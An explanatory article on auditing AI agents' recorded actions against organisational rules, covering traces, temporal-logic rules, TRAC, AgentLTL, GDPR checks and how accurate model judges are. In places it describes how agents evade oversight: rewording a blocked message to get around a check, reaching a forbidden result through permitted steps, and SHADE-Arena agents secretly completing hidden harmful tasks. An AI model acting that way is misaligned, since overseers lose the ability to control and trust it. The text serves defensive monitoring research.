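# Checking AI agents' recorded actions against rules: tracing and accountability after the fact

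## What does checking an AI agent's actions after the fact involve?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by using tools to take actions such as sending messages, moving money, editing files and calling other services. Checking its actions after the fact means recording them and later comparing the record with rules written by the organisation that runs the agent. The aim is to find out whether the agent followed the rules and, if it did not, who is accountable.

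*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, then drafts and sends an email on behalf of a member of staff. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company now has to establish what happened, whether the agent complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. According to the paper, nobody could answer these questions with confidence in most deployed agent systems. Existing tools log some steps but often leave out retries, approvals and hand-offs between agents, and few of them protect the log against later editing. This judgement is based on published tools and open-source projects, and commercial systems may keep better records that are not public.

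An action is a step that has an effect, or makes a request, outside the model. In the example, the database query, the call to the outside service and the sending of the email are actions, but the draft is only text until the agent sends it. The trace is the time-ordered record of one run of the agent, with its requests, its actions and their arguments, the results and any approvals. A policy is an organisation's statement, in ordinary language, of what an agent may or must do, such as "customer data must not leave the company without approval". A rule is a policy written precisely enough for a program to check it against a trace. A rule for that policy might be that whenever the agent has read the customer table, an approval must appear in the trace before any later call to the email tool. The operator is the organisation or person that deploys and runs the agent (many laws say "deployer").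 It may be a different company from the developer, which builds the model or the agent product.

### Before, during and after a run

An operator could have looked for trouble with this email at several moments, and each moment offers a different view.

Before release, testers can inspect the code and configuration and try the agent on prepared tasks. A scan of the company's agent might have found, in time for the developer to fix both problems, that the email tool wrote no structured log and had no place for an approval step. But testers cannot see the run that will later go wrong, and the system may change after they finish. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that users and deployers fine-tune models, connect them to new tools and restructure how they call the models, and that two agents from the same underlying system can have different tools and instructions.

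Runtime enforcement checks an action before it executes. The program making the check can read the proposed email, including its recipient, and can block it or hold it for a person to approve. This is the only form of oversight discussed here that could have kept the information inside the company during the run. Because the decision must be immediate, Chan and colleagues think real-time monitoring best suits clear rules, such as limits on which tools an agent may use or caps on usage. They also note that it need not leave a record to examine afterward. For example, some cloud providers offer business customers language models without logging, subject to live monitoring for abuse.

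Keeping good records does not have to slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts an agent's tool calls, allows, blocks or holds each one, and writes a signed record of the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is very little compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, and they tested it on 48 selected attacks and 500 harmless calls. The test shows that such recording is feasible, but it is weaker evidence of how well Aegis would work in a large company.

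An after-the-fact check starts from the stored trace. The auditor can look at the whole run, including the results of each action, and can add information that came to light later, such as a complaint from someone the agent emailed. She can also compare the traces of several agents, or test an old trace against a rule that nobody had thought of at the time. She cannot unsend the email, so her findings can only affect what happens next, for example through a correction to the customer, a new runtime rule or a penalty. If the trace never contained the text of the email, she cannot recover it from the trace alone, and adding a signature to a log does not prove that the log was unaltered before it was signed.

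Monitoring a running agent and auditing its log differ more in timing than in technique. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) observe in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* that any program that monitors a running agent can also audit a log, because an auditor can feed the program the log in successively longer pieces. An operator can therefore write a rule once and use it both to block actions and to review them.

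A model judge is a language model that reads a trace and gives an opinion on whether the agent violated a policy, either during a run or afterwards. It works directly from the policy in ordinary language, so it can assess whether an email "disclosed too much", which is hard to put into a rule. But its answer is only an opinion, and the same model may answer differently on another attempt. *AgentLTL* (2026), which presents a rule-based method for verifying traces, averaged five answers from its judge when comparing the two methods. On 1,917 traces, its rule for whether an agent's answer was grounded passed 20.9% of the answers, while a judge with access to the same traces passed 6.4%. The judge had to decide whether every factual claim had support, apparently a stricter test than the rule applied, so the gap does not prove either of them wrong. An operator who swaps one method for the other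 may therefore be checking for something different without noticing.

A check can also combine a language model with fixed rules. In the method of Alamdari and colleagues, a language model can label the individual events in a log (this step was a payment, that one a confirmation), and an ordinary program then applies the rule to the labels. They write the rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order in time. The program's reasoning is mathematically sound only if every label is correct, and a wrong label produces a wrong verdict that still looks rigorous.

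### Auditing, auditability and accountability

Auditing means reconstructing what an agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for someone to do this. The literature mostly agrees on these two definitions, but it uses "accountability" in both a weaker and a stronger sense.

Nian and colleagues use the weaker sense of accountability, in which a system is accountable when an auditor can determine whether it complied and assign responsibility for violations. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, require more: identifiable actors, a way for others to question them and hold them responsible, and the possibility of consequences, with records in support. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, similarly hold that an actor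 must answer to a forum that can question it, judge it and require a correction, and that a log can at most serve as evidence in that procedure.

The stronger sense of accountability is closer to what people ordinarily mean, and it makes the task considerably harder. Suppose the company keeps a perfect trace, confirms that its agent broke the rule on customer data, and files the finding away. This meets the weaker definition, but the customer would not call it accountability.

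Shi and DiFranzo found some sign of this imbalance in what builders and researchers publish. They reviewed 63 public sources on agent systems, 46 of them research papers, and recorded which mechanisms each one clearly described. Monitoring or traces were clearly described in 37 sources. Only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action and get a review, and it concerned AI design in general rather than a running agent. A single coder did most of the classification, and the sample was hand-picked. The count also misses any controls that haven't been published, so actual practice could be better.

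Nian and colleagues mainly claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition as they use "accountable", but it needs qualifying in the stronger sense of the word, because a court can make an operator bear a loss even if no one has worked out which component failed. Alamdari and colleagues cite Air Canada, which was held responsible in 2024 for false statements by its chatbot. Records matter most when the parties dispute what the agent did, or when several of them could be to blame.

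### What a defensible verdict needs

The result of a check is a verdict. Nian and colleagues break a defensible verdict into an action, the context in which it took place, a finding on compliance, a responsible party and a guarantee for the evidence. They derive one condition from each part:

- Action recoverability: the record contains the actions that matter, in enough detail for an auditor to reconstruct them.
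- Lifecycle coverage: the record extends to the phases around those actions, including retries, fallbacks, approvals and hand-offs.
- Policy checkability: the record holds every field that a program needs to decide whether the agent complied.
- Responsibility attribution: an auditor can follow the delegation chain, from the action back through tools and agents to the person who gave the task.
- Evidence integrity: an auditor can detect whether anyone has altered the record.

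The second condition is the least obvious, but the email example shows why it is needed. Suppose the agent first tried to send a different message, a policy check blocked it, the agent reworded the text, and a person approved the second version. If the log contained only the database query and the final email, the auditor could not tell a routine message from a retry that got around a block.

The third condition leads to a verdict that people tend to forget, "undecidable from the record", in addition to "complied" and "violated". If a rule requires prior approval and no relevant entry has a field for approvals, even a log of millions of events can't show whether the agent complied. One omission in a log's design can make a whole class of rules impossible to check. Nian and colleagues propose a set of coverage metrics to measure how often this happens.

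Nian and colleagues confine their framework to structural policies, such as a requirement that the user approve a certain tool before the agent uses it. They leave open how to decide policies that depend on meaning, such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", and the recipient's complaint was about this kind of disclosure. A structural check could show that the agent sent the email without approval, or after reading a protected table, but a person or a model judge would still have to decide whether the email disclosed too much. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not fully audited a single deployed system under all five conditions, and that they have no formal proof that five are enough. The list is best read as a set of ways an audit can fail.

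### Where the approach came from

Much of this is older than language models. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, from the 1980s, set the objective that authorised staff be able to audit any action that might expose classified or other sensitive information on US computers, using data detailed enough to trace events. The guide let each installation choose what to record according to its needs. A later design principle from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, described in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), requires that security-relevant actions be traceable to the entity on whose behalf they are taken. This is even more relevant to agents, because that entity is rarely the program that made the call.

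Computer scientists have also argued for relying on such records. *Accountability in Computing* notes that passwords and firewalls are preventive, because they stop an unauthorised party before it reaches the data. *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) summarises a different approach from Weitzner and colleagues, who drew a parallel with law enforcement and suggested building systems in which leaks are easy to trace, then leaving punishment to existing law. Checking an agent's actions after the fact follows the same reasoning, so it also depends on a legal system that acts on the evidence it is given.

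The practice of comparing a log with an explicit standard comes from the study of business processes. Companies often have both a log of what their staff and software did and a model of how the process should run. Rozinat and van der Aalst, in *Conformance Checking of Processes Based on Monitoring Real Behavior*, asked whether the two agree. An auditor can replay the log on the model and look for deviations that suggest fraud or waste. Alamdari and colleagues draw directly on this tradition and note that agents make checking harder. Traditional monitoring assumes that each event has a well-defined meaning, but an agent produces free text, which someone or something has to interpret before a rule can apply.

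More recent work connects these techniques to governance. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) treats traceability as a way to put accountability into practice, and asks for records of how and why people built a system as well as what it did. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats transparency as a weaker demand than traceability, which ties the information to a goal, such as finding out why a system entered a dangerous state. In 2024, Chan and colleagues looked specifically at how to find out where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. They proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, with the logs mainly for attribution and forensics after an incident. They also warned that when agents act for people in many parts of life, information about the agents comes close to information about their users.

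### The claim and its difficulties

Alamdari and colleagues make the most developed current case for the approach. They argue that organisations should write their own rules, because acceptable behaviour depends on the product, the sector and the jurisdiction. A rule might forbid an agent from shipping before payment is confirmed, or from processing a transaction above $10,000 without human authorisation. Their program then checks the log and reports which rule the agent violated, along with a "witness", the sequence of steps, inputs and outputs that led to the verdict. If this works, linking actions to customised rules should support both tracing and accountability.

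An auditor can use a witness to find the step at which the email went out, but the witness does not by itself show who is responsible. That may be the person who gave the task, the agent that passed it on or the company that supplied the faulty tool. Determining which of them is responsible is the problem of attribution.

The record can also be incomplete. The company's trace may stop where an outside service begins, and that service usually has information only about the requests it received. Even when the record is complete, there may be no rule covering what went wrong, or a program may be unable to decide whether the rule was broken.

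Evasion is harder to measure because successful evasion leaves little evidence. An agent might reach a forbidden result through a series of permitted steps. An operator might edit the log or never turn it on. Chan and colleagues point out that someone who wants to avoid scrutiny can run a downloadable model on their own hardware, so that no deployer's records cover it.

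## How is a policy turned into a rule and checked against a log?

To check a log against a policy, an auditor has to state the policy, choose the events and fields it depends on, write the rule, label the events in the trace, evaluate the rule on those labels, and report the events that prove a violation. Most of the difficulty is in the early steps. Once the rule and the labels exist, a short program can do the rest and will give the same answer every time.

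Take a small invented case in which a company's agent handles a client's file:

1. The user asks the agent to email client A.
2. The agent reads a confidential record.
3. The agent tries to email A, and the mail tool blocks the message because nobody has approved it.
4. A manager approves an email to A.
5. The agent sends the email to A.
6. The agent sends an email to partner B.
7. The agent closes the case.

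The company has three policies. The agent may send an email only if its recipient was approved earlier (R1). The agent may not write to anyone the user did not name (R2). Whenever the agent reads a confidential record, it must eventually close the case (R3), perhaps because closing the case ends its access to the record.

### Choosing the events and fields

R1 depends on sent emails and approvals, the recipient in each, and the result of each attempt to send. If the log records only that the agent called the email tool, event 3 looks like a sent email, and the auditor will wrongly report a violation for the one message that the company's controls stopped. R2 depends on the people the user named, and those names are in free text.

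To check R3, an auditor must know whether the record was confidential, which the trace may not show. The tool returned the text of the record, and the classification is in another database. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes violations of this kind, where compliance depends on facts about a person or document, or on earlier history, that the agent could not see when it acted. Unlike the agent, the auditor can look up the classification afterwards. But she needs the classification as it stood when the agent read the record, and many databases keep only the current one.

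A list of tool calls may not show who owns an order or how the customer paid for it, so checking some rules requires querying the company's systems as well as the trace. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a runtime system for shops and airlines whose rules can look up both facts.

### A logic for order in time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) dates from 1977, when the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed it for reasoning about programs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that LTL and its offshoots have become the main language for specifying what agents may plan to do. A formula starts from propositions, which are simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "an email to B went out". It joins them with "not" (¬), "and", "or" and "if … then" (→), and with temporal operators:

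- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or at some later step.
- G p ("always"): p holds now and at every later step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before that.

"Eventually" and "always" are shorthand. F p means "true until p", and G p means ¬F¬p, that is, p never fails.

The original logic describes infinite traces, but a log ends. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses the version for finite traces, in which F p is false if the log ends before p happens. It also distinguishes four states that a rule can be in after each event. A rule is currently satisfied if the trace so far satisfies it but some continuation would violate it, and permanently satisfied if no continuation would. It is currently violated if the trace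 so far violates it but some continuation would satisfy it, and permanently violated if no continuation would.

Plain LTL has a fixed list of propositions, so it has no general way to express "approval for *that* recipient". *AgentLTL* adds the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", which range over values in the trace. The program collects the recipients, here A and B, writes one copy of the rule for each, and checks the copies separately. Winkler and colleagues also allow comparisons between numbers, including between a quantity's values at one step and the next, so a rule can cap a payment or track a balance.

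With recipients available, the three policies become:

- R1: for every recipient x, ¬sent(x) W approved(x)
- R2: for every recipient x, ¬sent(x) W named(x)
- R3: G(read → F close)

W means "weak until". It works like U, except that the second event need never happen as long as the first condition holds to the end. With U, R1 would fail for a client whom the user named but the agent never emailed, because no approval ever came.

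### Running the check

The table gives the label for each event and the state of each rule once that event has happened.

| Event | Label | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | named(A) | holds | holds | holds |
| 2 | read | holds | holds | open |
| 3 | none, because the tool blocked the email | holds | holds | open |
| 4 | approved(A) | holds | holds | open |
| 5 | sent(A) | holds | holds | open |
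| 6 | sent(B) | violated | violated | open |
| 7 | close | violated | violated | holds |

The email to client A at event 5 complies with the rules because the approval at event 4 came first. Event 6 violates R1 because nobody had approved an email to B, and R2 because the user had named only A. Both violations are permanent. Even if a manager approved the email to B a minute later, R1 would still be violated because it requires the approval to come before the email.

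Under R3, by contrast, the agent has a duty to close the case from event 2 onwards, and until event 7 it has neither met nor broken that duty. Winkler and colleagues would call this a current violation, but it would be an actual violation only if the log ended before the agent closed the case. A program that blocks actions in real time cannot enforce R3, because the agent might still close the case later. *AgentLTL* leaves such rules until the trace is complete, so "eventually" duties are well suited to checks after the fact. R3 has no deadline, so an agent that closed the case a year later would comply. A company that objects to such a delay has to put a time limit in the rule.

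If the company had written R1 more crudely, as "some approval came before the first email", the formula would be ¬sent W approved, which doesn't mention recipients. The approval at event 4 would satisfy this rule permanently, so event 6 would pass, as would any number of further emails to anyone. The verdict would be "complied" even with a complete log and a program with no bugs.

An auditor can easily write the crude version by accident. *AgentLTL* has a ready-made predicate, Before, which compares the first occurrences of two tool calls. Suppose the log records approvals as calls, and the auditor requires the approval tool to come before the email tool. The first email call, at event 3, comes before the approval, so the check fails even though that email was blocked. If she excludes blocked calls, the check passes and misses event 6. To get the right answer, she has to match each sent email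 to an approval by recipient.

### Letting a model label and a program reason

In a well-structured log, a few lines of code can extract a label such as approved(A). The request at event 1 is harder to label because the user may have written "let the client know, and loop in whoever needs it on the partner side". Deciding whether that names B requires interpretation, which a language model can at least attempt.

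In TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), the method of Alamdari and colleagues, the model that labels the events (the labeller) handles such questions, and an ordinary program checks the pattern. After each event, the program rewrites the rule into what the rest of the trace must still satisfy, a technique called "progression".

R3, for example, starts as G(read → F close). After event 2 the program rewrites it as "F close, and G(read → F close)", which is the new duty plus the standing rule. Events 3 to 6 change nothing. Event 7 removes the duty and leaves the standing rule. The copy of R1 for partner B, ¬sent(B) W approved(B), stays the same for five events and becomes False at event 6. TRAC reports a violation when a rule has become False, satisfaction when it has become True, and "not violated or satisfied yet" otherwise.

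Each time an event changes the formula, TRAC adds the event, its labels and the remaining formula to the witness, which is the evidence for the verdict. For R1 and partner B, the only event in the witness is event 6. This evidence is correct but limited, because the violation is an email sent without approval, and no event records the missing approval. An auditor who relies on this witness is therefore also relying on the log to contain every approval that anyone gave.

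TRAC assumes that a trace never ends, so it never gives a final verdict on R3. Even after event 7 the result is "not violated or satisfied yet", since the agent could always open another record. An auditor with a closed log should use the finite reading instead. The basic algorithm also finds only the first violation of each rule, because a formula that has become False stays False. A variant, TRAC with Reset, catches repeat offences by restoring the original rule after every final verdict. With R1 as written above, this variant would wrongly report the properly approved email at event 5 as a violation, because the approval at event 4 satisfies the copy for A and the program then resets it. To fix this, the labeller should keep track of approvals, and the rule should be written as "always, if the agent sends to A, an approval for A came earlier".

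With progression, an operator can add or drop a rule without rebuilding anything, as long as the labeller already covers the propositions involved, which helps companies that change their rules often. The operator can also see which rule failed. Alamdari and colleagues report that separating labelling from logic detects violations better than using a model judge.

### What a compliance score means

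Some operators will want one number for a whole run. In *AgentLTL* each rule has a positive weight, and the score is

score = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

If R1 has a weight of 5, R2 a weight of 3 and R3 a weight of 2, the trace scores 1 − 8/10 = 0.2 because it violates R1 and R2. With the crude version of R1, it would score 0.7.

The score depends on how the rules are weighted and counted, as well as on what the agent did. If the company swapped the weights of R1 and R3, the trace would score 0.5. An agent that had written to B a hundred times would still score 0.2, because a broken rule counts only once. In the benchmark for *AgentLTL*, the order of tool calls has a weight of 4 and exact arguments have a weight of 1, so that one early arithmetic mistake doesn't ruin the whole score. That is sensible for training a model, one of the uses the researchers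 intended. It is a poor fit for disclosure rules, because the recipient of an email is an argument and would get the lower weight.

A score of 0.2 also doesn't establish who was responsible. The agent may have added B on its own initiative, or it may have followed an instruction in a document it read. The mail tool blocked the unapproved email at event 3 but let the one at event 6 through, which is how it would behave if its developer had given it the crude version of R1. In that case, much of the blame would belong to whoever wrote that check, and no choice of weights would reveal it. The researchers recommend using the score as one signal among several and warn that perfect compliance does not make a harmful procedure safe.

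### Who writes the rules, and what gets lost

In *AgentLTL*, experts write the constraints directly in terms of the agent's tools, so no ordinary language has to be translated. This shifts the work to people who know both the business and the notation, and *AgentLTL* does not examine what happens when they make mistakes. The alternative is autoformalisation, which *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) defines as turning informal language into formal statements that a machine can reason about. Today a language model usually does the translating.

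*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested language models on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. The models identified the individual propositions well but struggled to combine them into the right logic. In one case, a model read "unless" as "not", when the requirement meant "until a condition occurs". The same mistake in R1 would turn "no email unless someone has approved it" into "no email, and no approval". In another case, a model dropped an "if … then", and the error carried through every later step.

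*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports good results when a requirement splits cleanly into a trigger, a response and a period of time. One requirement that did not split this way was for a calling system in which only the user who started the call may talk and the others may only listen. The models often formalised the rule for the speaker and left out the listeners, or the reverse. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists such omissions among the usual failures, along with formulas that are stronger than the original sentence and formulas that cover only the common case.

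People also leave out parts of a policy when they turn it into a rule. Kamath and colleagues' retail policy requires the agent to confirm a customer's identity by email, or by name and postcode, before it does anything else. Their example rule accepts only email and applies only to the tool that reads orders, so an agent that confirmed identity by name and postcode would fail the check unless another rule covered that case. A second policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Their rule for it accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name and does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. The researchers call this a faithful translation. The omission may do no harm if the refund tool makes those checks itself, but an auditor who reads only the verdict wouldn't know whether it does.

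Sometimes a policy has no single correct translation. R1 as written lets one approval for A cover every later email to A. A manager may have thought she was approving only one message, and the wording "every email needs earlier approval for its recipient" doesn't settle which reading is right. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) describes a sentence as ambiguous when it has several valid readings that lead to different conclusions. It cites a 2023 experiment in which people judged 32% of GPT-4's attempts to spell out such readings correct, compared with 90% of those written by humans. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the gap may well have narrowed. But a better model can only list the readings, and the company still has to choose one. Some tools, such as NL2Spec, build this in by asking the user questions when a requirement is ambiguous. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, which describes NL2Spec,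 still concludes that the gap in meaning between the policy and the formula "remains unclosed".

Testing a rule on a few traces with known answers takes little effort and can catch its errors. If the compliance officer marks event 6 as a violation by hand, the first test will show that the crude R1 misses it.

Alamdari and colleagues concede that it may be difficult to find any formula for a vaguely worded policy. In one of their examples, a customer-service agent must greet people "warmly", and the logic can handle this only if the labeller decides what counts as warm. They also warn of the "Formalism Trap", in which a formula stands in for a social idea that it doesn't fully capture, and note that someone has to choose what to monitor and whose interests come first. With customised rules, the operator makes that choice, even though the operator's own conduct may be in dispute.

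Policies can also contradict each other, sometimes only after a particular event. Suppose the company has a fourth policy: once an email has gone to a partner, the case must stay open. After event 6 the agent cannot comply with both this policy and R3, which requires it to close the case. A program that checks the rules one at a time will report that the agent broke a rule, either at event 7 if it closes the case or at the end of the log if it leaves the case open. The method of Winkler and colleagues tests after each event whether any continuation of the log could still satisfy what remains of a rule. If the auditor joins the two rules into one formula, the test detects the contradiction at event 6, before the agent has broken either rule. TRAC would probably miss it, since simple rewriting does not always detect that the remaining formula has become impossible to satisfy.

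### Which version of the rule?

A verdict holds only for a particular version of a rule. Suppose the company adopted R2 the day after the email went to B. Event 6 violates both R1 and R2 under today's rules, but it violated only R1 under the rules in force at the time. Checking older logs against R2 is still useful because it shows how often agents wrote to people whom nobody had named, though those cases were not violations of R2 when they happened.

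An operator could also use hindsight to its advantage by writing the crude R1 after a complaint, running it on the log, and truthfully reporting that the agent passed. An outsider who sees the verdict without a dated copy of the rule cannot tell that the rule was written after the complaint.

The verdict can change even if the rule's text does not, because it also depends on the labeller, including its model and prompt, and on lookup tables such as the list of confidential records. If an agent runs for a long time, the policy may also change between the approval at event 4 and the email at event 5. The log must then record the version in force at each event, and the company must decide whether old approvals still count. *AgentLTL* avoids this by checking each trace against one specification written before the run. The researchers acknowledge that their framework therefore cannot follow a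 procedure that properly changes midway, for instance when an agent skips a step because an earlier search found nothing.

### Violations that no single step commits

In the seven-event trace, the auditor can point to event 6. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe cases where she has no single event to point to, because every step passes the check that applies to it but the run as a whole violates the policy. They recommend keeping a store of versioned policies and exceptions for such checks, and distinguish four patterns.

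A *cumulative sum violation* is the simplest. A purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day in total. It makes three purchases of $90 in one day, each under $100 but together totaling $270. Even a perfectly accurate check on single purchases would miss this, because only the daily total breaks a rule.

In *threshold laundering*, a figure is checked against a limit before the figure is final. For example, an insurer refers any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the account is not referred. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, bringing the total to $285,000, but the insurer does not repeat the check. The insurer could move the check to the end, but a process with several limits may have no single point at which every figure is final.

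*Authority creep* concerns who gets to decide. An account with three or more material exceptions must go to a senior underwriter. The first component finds four. Later components resolve an address mismatch, remove a duplicate loss and classify a difference in floor area as immaterial, so the router receives only one exception and does not escalate the account. None of the later components had authority over escalation, and none alone would have prevented it, since removing one exception from four leaves three. If only two of them act, the second to run takes the count below the threshold, so which component appears responsible depends on the order in which they run.

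This example may not be a violation. Kurady and colleagues say that a judgement call counts as authority creep, but correcting an error, such as deleting a duplicate, does not. If the address mismatch and the repeated loss were plain errors, the account had only two real exceptions and never needed escalation. An auditor would first have to decide whether they were errors.

In *context collapse*, the decision-maker works from a summary of a summary. For example, an insurance application contains five facts that point towards a referral. Each hand-off drops one or two of them for a defensible reason, and the underwriter approves a file that contains only one. The log still contains a genuine approval by an authorised person. R1 has the same weakness. If the agent had shown the manager a description at event 4 that left out the confidential record, she might have approved an email she would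 otherwise have stopped, and R1 would still hold.

Kurady and colleagues propose that the auditor recompute each quantity from the original records, using the policy's own definitions, instead of trusting the figure the process reported. For the purchases, a program adds a running total to the trace and checks G(total ≤ 250), which fails at the third purchase. Winkler and colleagues note that when the logic includes arithmetic, no program can always determine whether a rule can still be satisfied. An auditor with a finished log doesn't need that prediction, because she can compute the totals. She does need to know whose spending a total covers. If two agents each spend $180 from one $250 budget, she will find the violation only by adding their spending together.

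For context collapse, recomputing means making the decision again from the full application, which can cost nearly as much as having a person make it in the first place. Words like "material" also still have to be interpreted. If the auditor uses a language model similar to the one that discarded the exception, it may make the same mistake. Kurady and colleagues work with constructed cases and have not tested a detector, so they do not estimate how common these violations are.

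### Data-protection duties as rules

Laws can go through the same steps as company policies. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, did this for four principles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Their system, C-Trace, records a run as six kinds of event: user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests. It labels events with the categories of personal data they carry and the purposes they serve. A policy file for each deployment lists the permitted purposes, the data each one needs, and the purpose of each tool. The four rules are:

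- Consent: before the agent processes personal data for a purpose, the trace must contain a consent for that purpose, unless the operator can rely on a legitimate interest.
- Purpose limitation: every purpose that an event serves must be on the declared list.
- Data minimisation: a tool call may carry only data that at least one of its purposes needs.
- Erasure: once a person has asked for deletion, no later event may disclose that person's identifier.

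In one example, a customer tells a shopping agent that she agreed to marketing yesterday and asks it to sign her up. The agent calls the marketing tool with her email address. The check reports a violation because her message is only text, and a consent event can come only from the company's own opt-in mechanism. If she did opt in yesterday, the verdict is right only if today's trace includes the company's consent records. Violations of the erasure rule have better evidence than violations of R1, because they are shown by two recorded events, the request and the later disclosure, rather than by the absence of a consent event.

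The consent rule, as written, has the same weakness as the crude R1. It requires earlier consent for the purpose but doesn't specify whose. That is harmless in a conversation with one customer, but in a log that covers many customers, one person's opt-in would permit marketing to all of them. The formula also doesn't account for withdrawal, although the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time. A customer who opted in on Monday and out on Tuesday could receive an email on Wednesday without violating the rule. A stricter version would name the person and require that they had not withdrawn consent since giving it. Operators can replace the rules without changing the rest of the system, so this fault is easy to repair once someone notices it.

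C-Trace blocks actions as they happen and keeps an audit trace that includes blocked attempts. Kahani and colleagues also wrote the rules in Rego, a widely used policy language, so that an outside auditor can run them on a stored trace with standard software. The two versions agreed on all 720 test traces, which is good evidence that they encode the same policy. It is only weak evidence that the team read the law correctly, because the same people wrote both versions.

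The researchers describe their rules as one reasonable reading of the GDPR. They gave a language model the text of the relevant articles and had it label 251 of the violations independently. It agreed with their classification every time on erasure but only 71% of the time on consent. They attribute the difference to ambiguity over when a company that reuses a customer-support channel for another purpose needs fresh consent. The company has to settle that question with a lawyer before anyone writes the formula.

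## How often do the checks get it right?

In tests published in 2026, the better model-based checks missed between a sixth and two-fifths of the violations and wrongly flagged between 1% and 12% of the compliant runs. None of these tests used a company's own logs.

The rates of missed violations and false alarms both matter, because a check can lower one by raising the other. *PROBE* (2026) trains a model to provoke policy violations by tool-using agents, and for some policies a model judge decides whether a violation occurred. Two of the researchers labelled 207 cases by hand to test the judge. It had missed only 4 of about 42 violations, but it had also flagged 121 of the roughly 165 cases that the researchers considered compliant, so about three in four of its flags were false alarms.

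### Rules about order

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC with model judges that worked from the log and the rules in ordinary language. In TRAC, a model labels the events and a program applies the rules. The logs came from three simulated environments, where the agents had the rules but sometimes broke them. In a delivery game, agents moved 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. A cooking game had four rules, one of which required the agent to examine any item in the step after taking it. A game about school science had five rules, one of which was to measure a substance's temperature before putting it in a box.

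Each method had to identify every violation at every step. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of violations that the method finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method that finds 8 of 10 violations and raises 8 false alarms has a recall of 0.8, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of about 0.62.

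Over 40 runs, TRAC scored highest in all three environments. With a small model as its labeller, it matched or beat much larger models working as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers published these scores as a bar chart without values, so the size of the lead is hard to state. Giving some of the judges a correct list of what was true at each step did not reliably help them. They apparently recognised individual events well enough but made mistakes when reasoning about the order.

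The correct answers came from running TRAC itself on labels produced by exact code instead of a model. The test could therefore expose labelling mistakes but not a badly translated rule, and a judge that interpreted a rule differently from the formula scored lower even if its interpretation was reasonable. Labelling was also much harder in the delivery game, where every model was right 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 98% or 99% in the science game. TRAC still beat the judges in the delivery game, but with about one label in five wrong, that doesn't mean an auditor could trust its verdicts.

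To find out where judges fail, the researchers generated traces of random observations, such as a red oval next to a deer, and asked models whether one event eventually followed another. Because the content was random, models could not infer the answer from knowing, say, that a payment usually follows an invoice. Half of the traces satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50%. Smaller models became less accurate when the two events were about 10 steps apart, and their accuracy fell to nearly 50% as the gap grew towards 1,000 steps. Larger models stayed accurate on this simple rule. On a complicated rule with 16 alternative sequences of events, their accuracy also fell with distance, and the smaller models' accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

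Accuracy also fell as the number of rules to check at once rose from 1 to 20. Smaller models did worse even on simple rules, and larger models did worse on complicated ones. Wording the rule more precisely, or adding its LTL formula, did not reliably improve accuracy.

These results matter for rules like R3 in the earlier example, which requires an agent to eventually close a case after it reads a confidential record. Thousands of events might separate the two actions in a real log, but that distance doesn't affect a program's check. However, the tested models date from 2025 or earlier and had to answer without tools. Newer models can probably handle longer gaps, and a judge that can write and run a short script might avoid the problem altogether.

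### Facts from several steps

Each time a company writes a new policy, a model judge has to reread every stored trace to apply it. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to avoid this rereading. One model, the writer, reads each trace once and produces a *ledger*, a short factual account of what the agent did, including recipients, amounts and outcomes. The writer never sees a policy, so the company can use the same ledger for policies it has not written yet. Later, a second model, the reader, receives the ledger and one policy, but not the original trace, and gives a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

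The researchers used 900 traces, 300 from each of three benchmarks. The SHADE-Arena traces are long, and in half of them the agent completed a hidden harmful task alongside its assigned one. The τ-bench traces record customer service for airlines and shops, and the τ²-bench traces record telephone support. Scripts computed the correct verdicts from the tool results, so the verdicts did not depend on another model's judgment.

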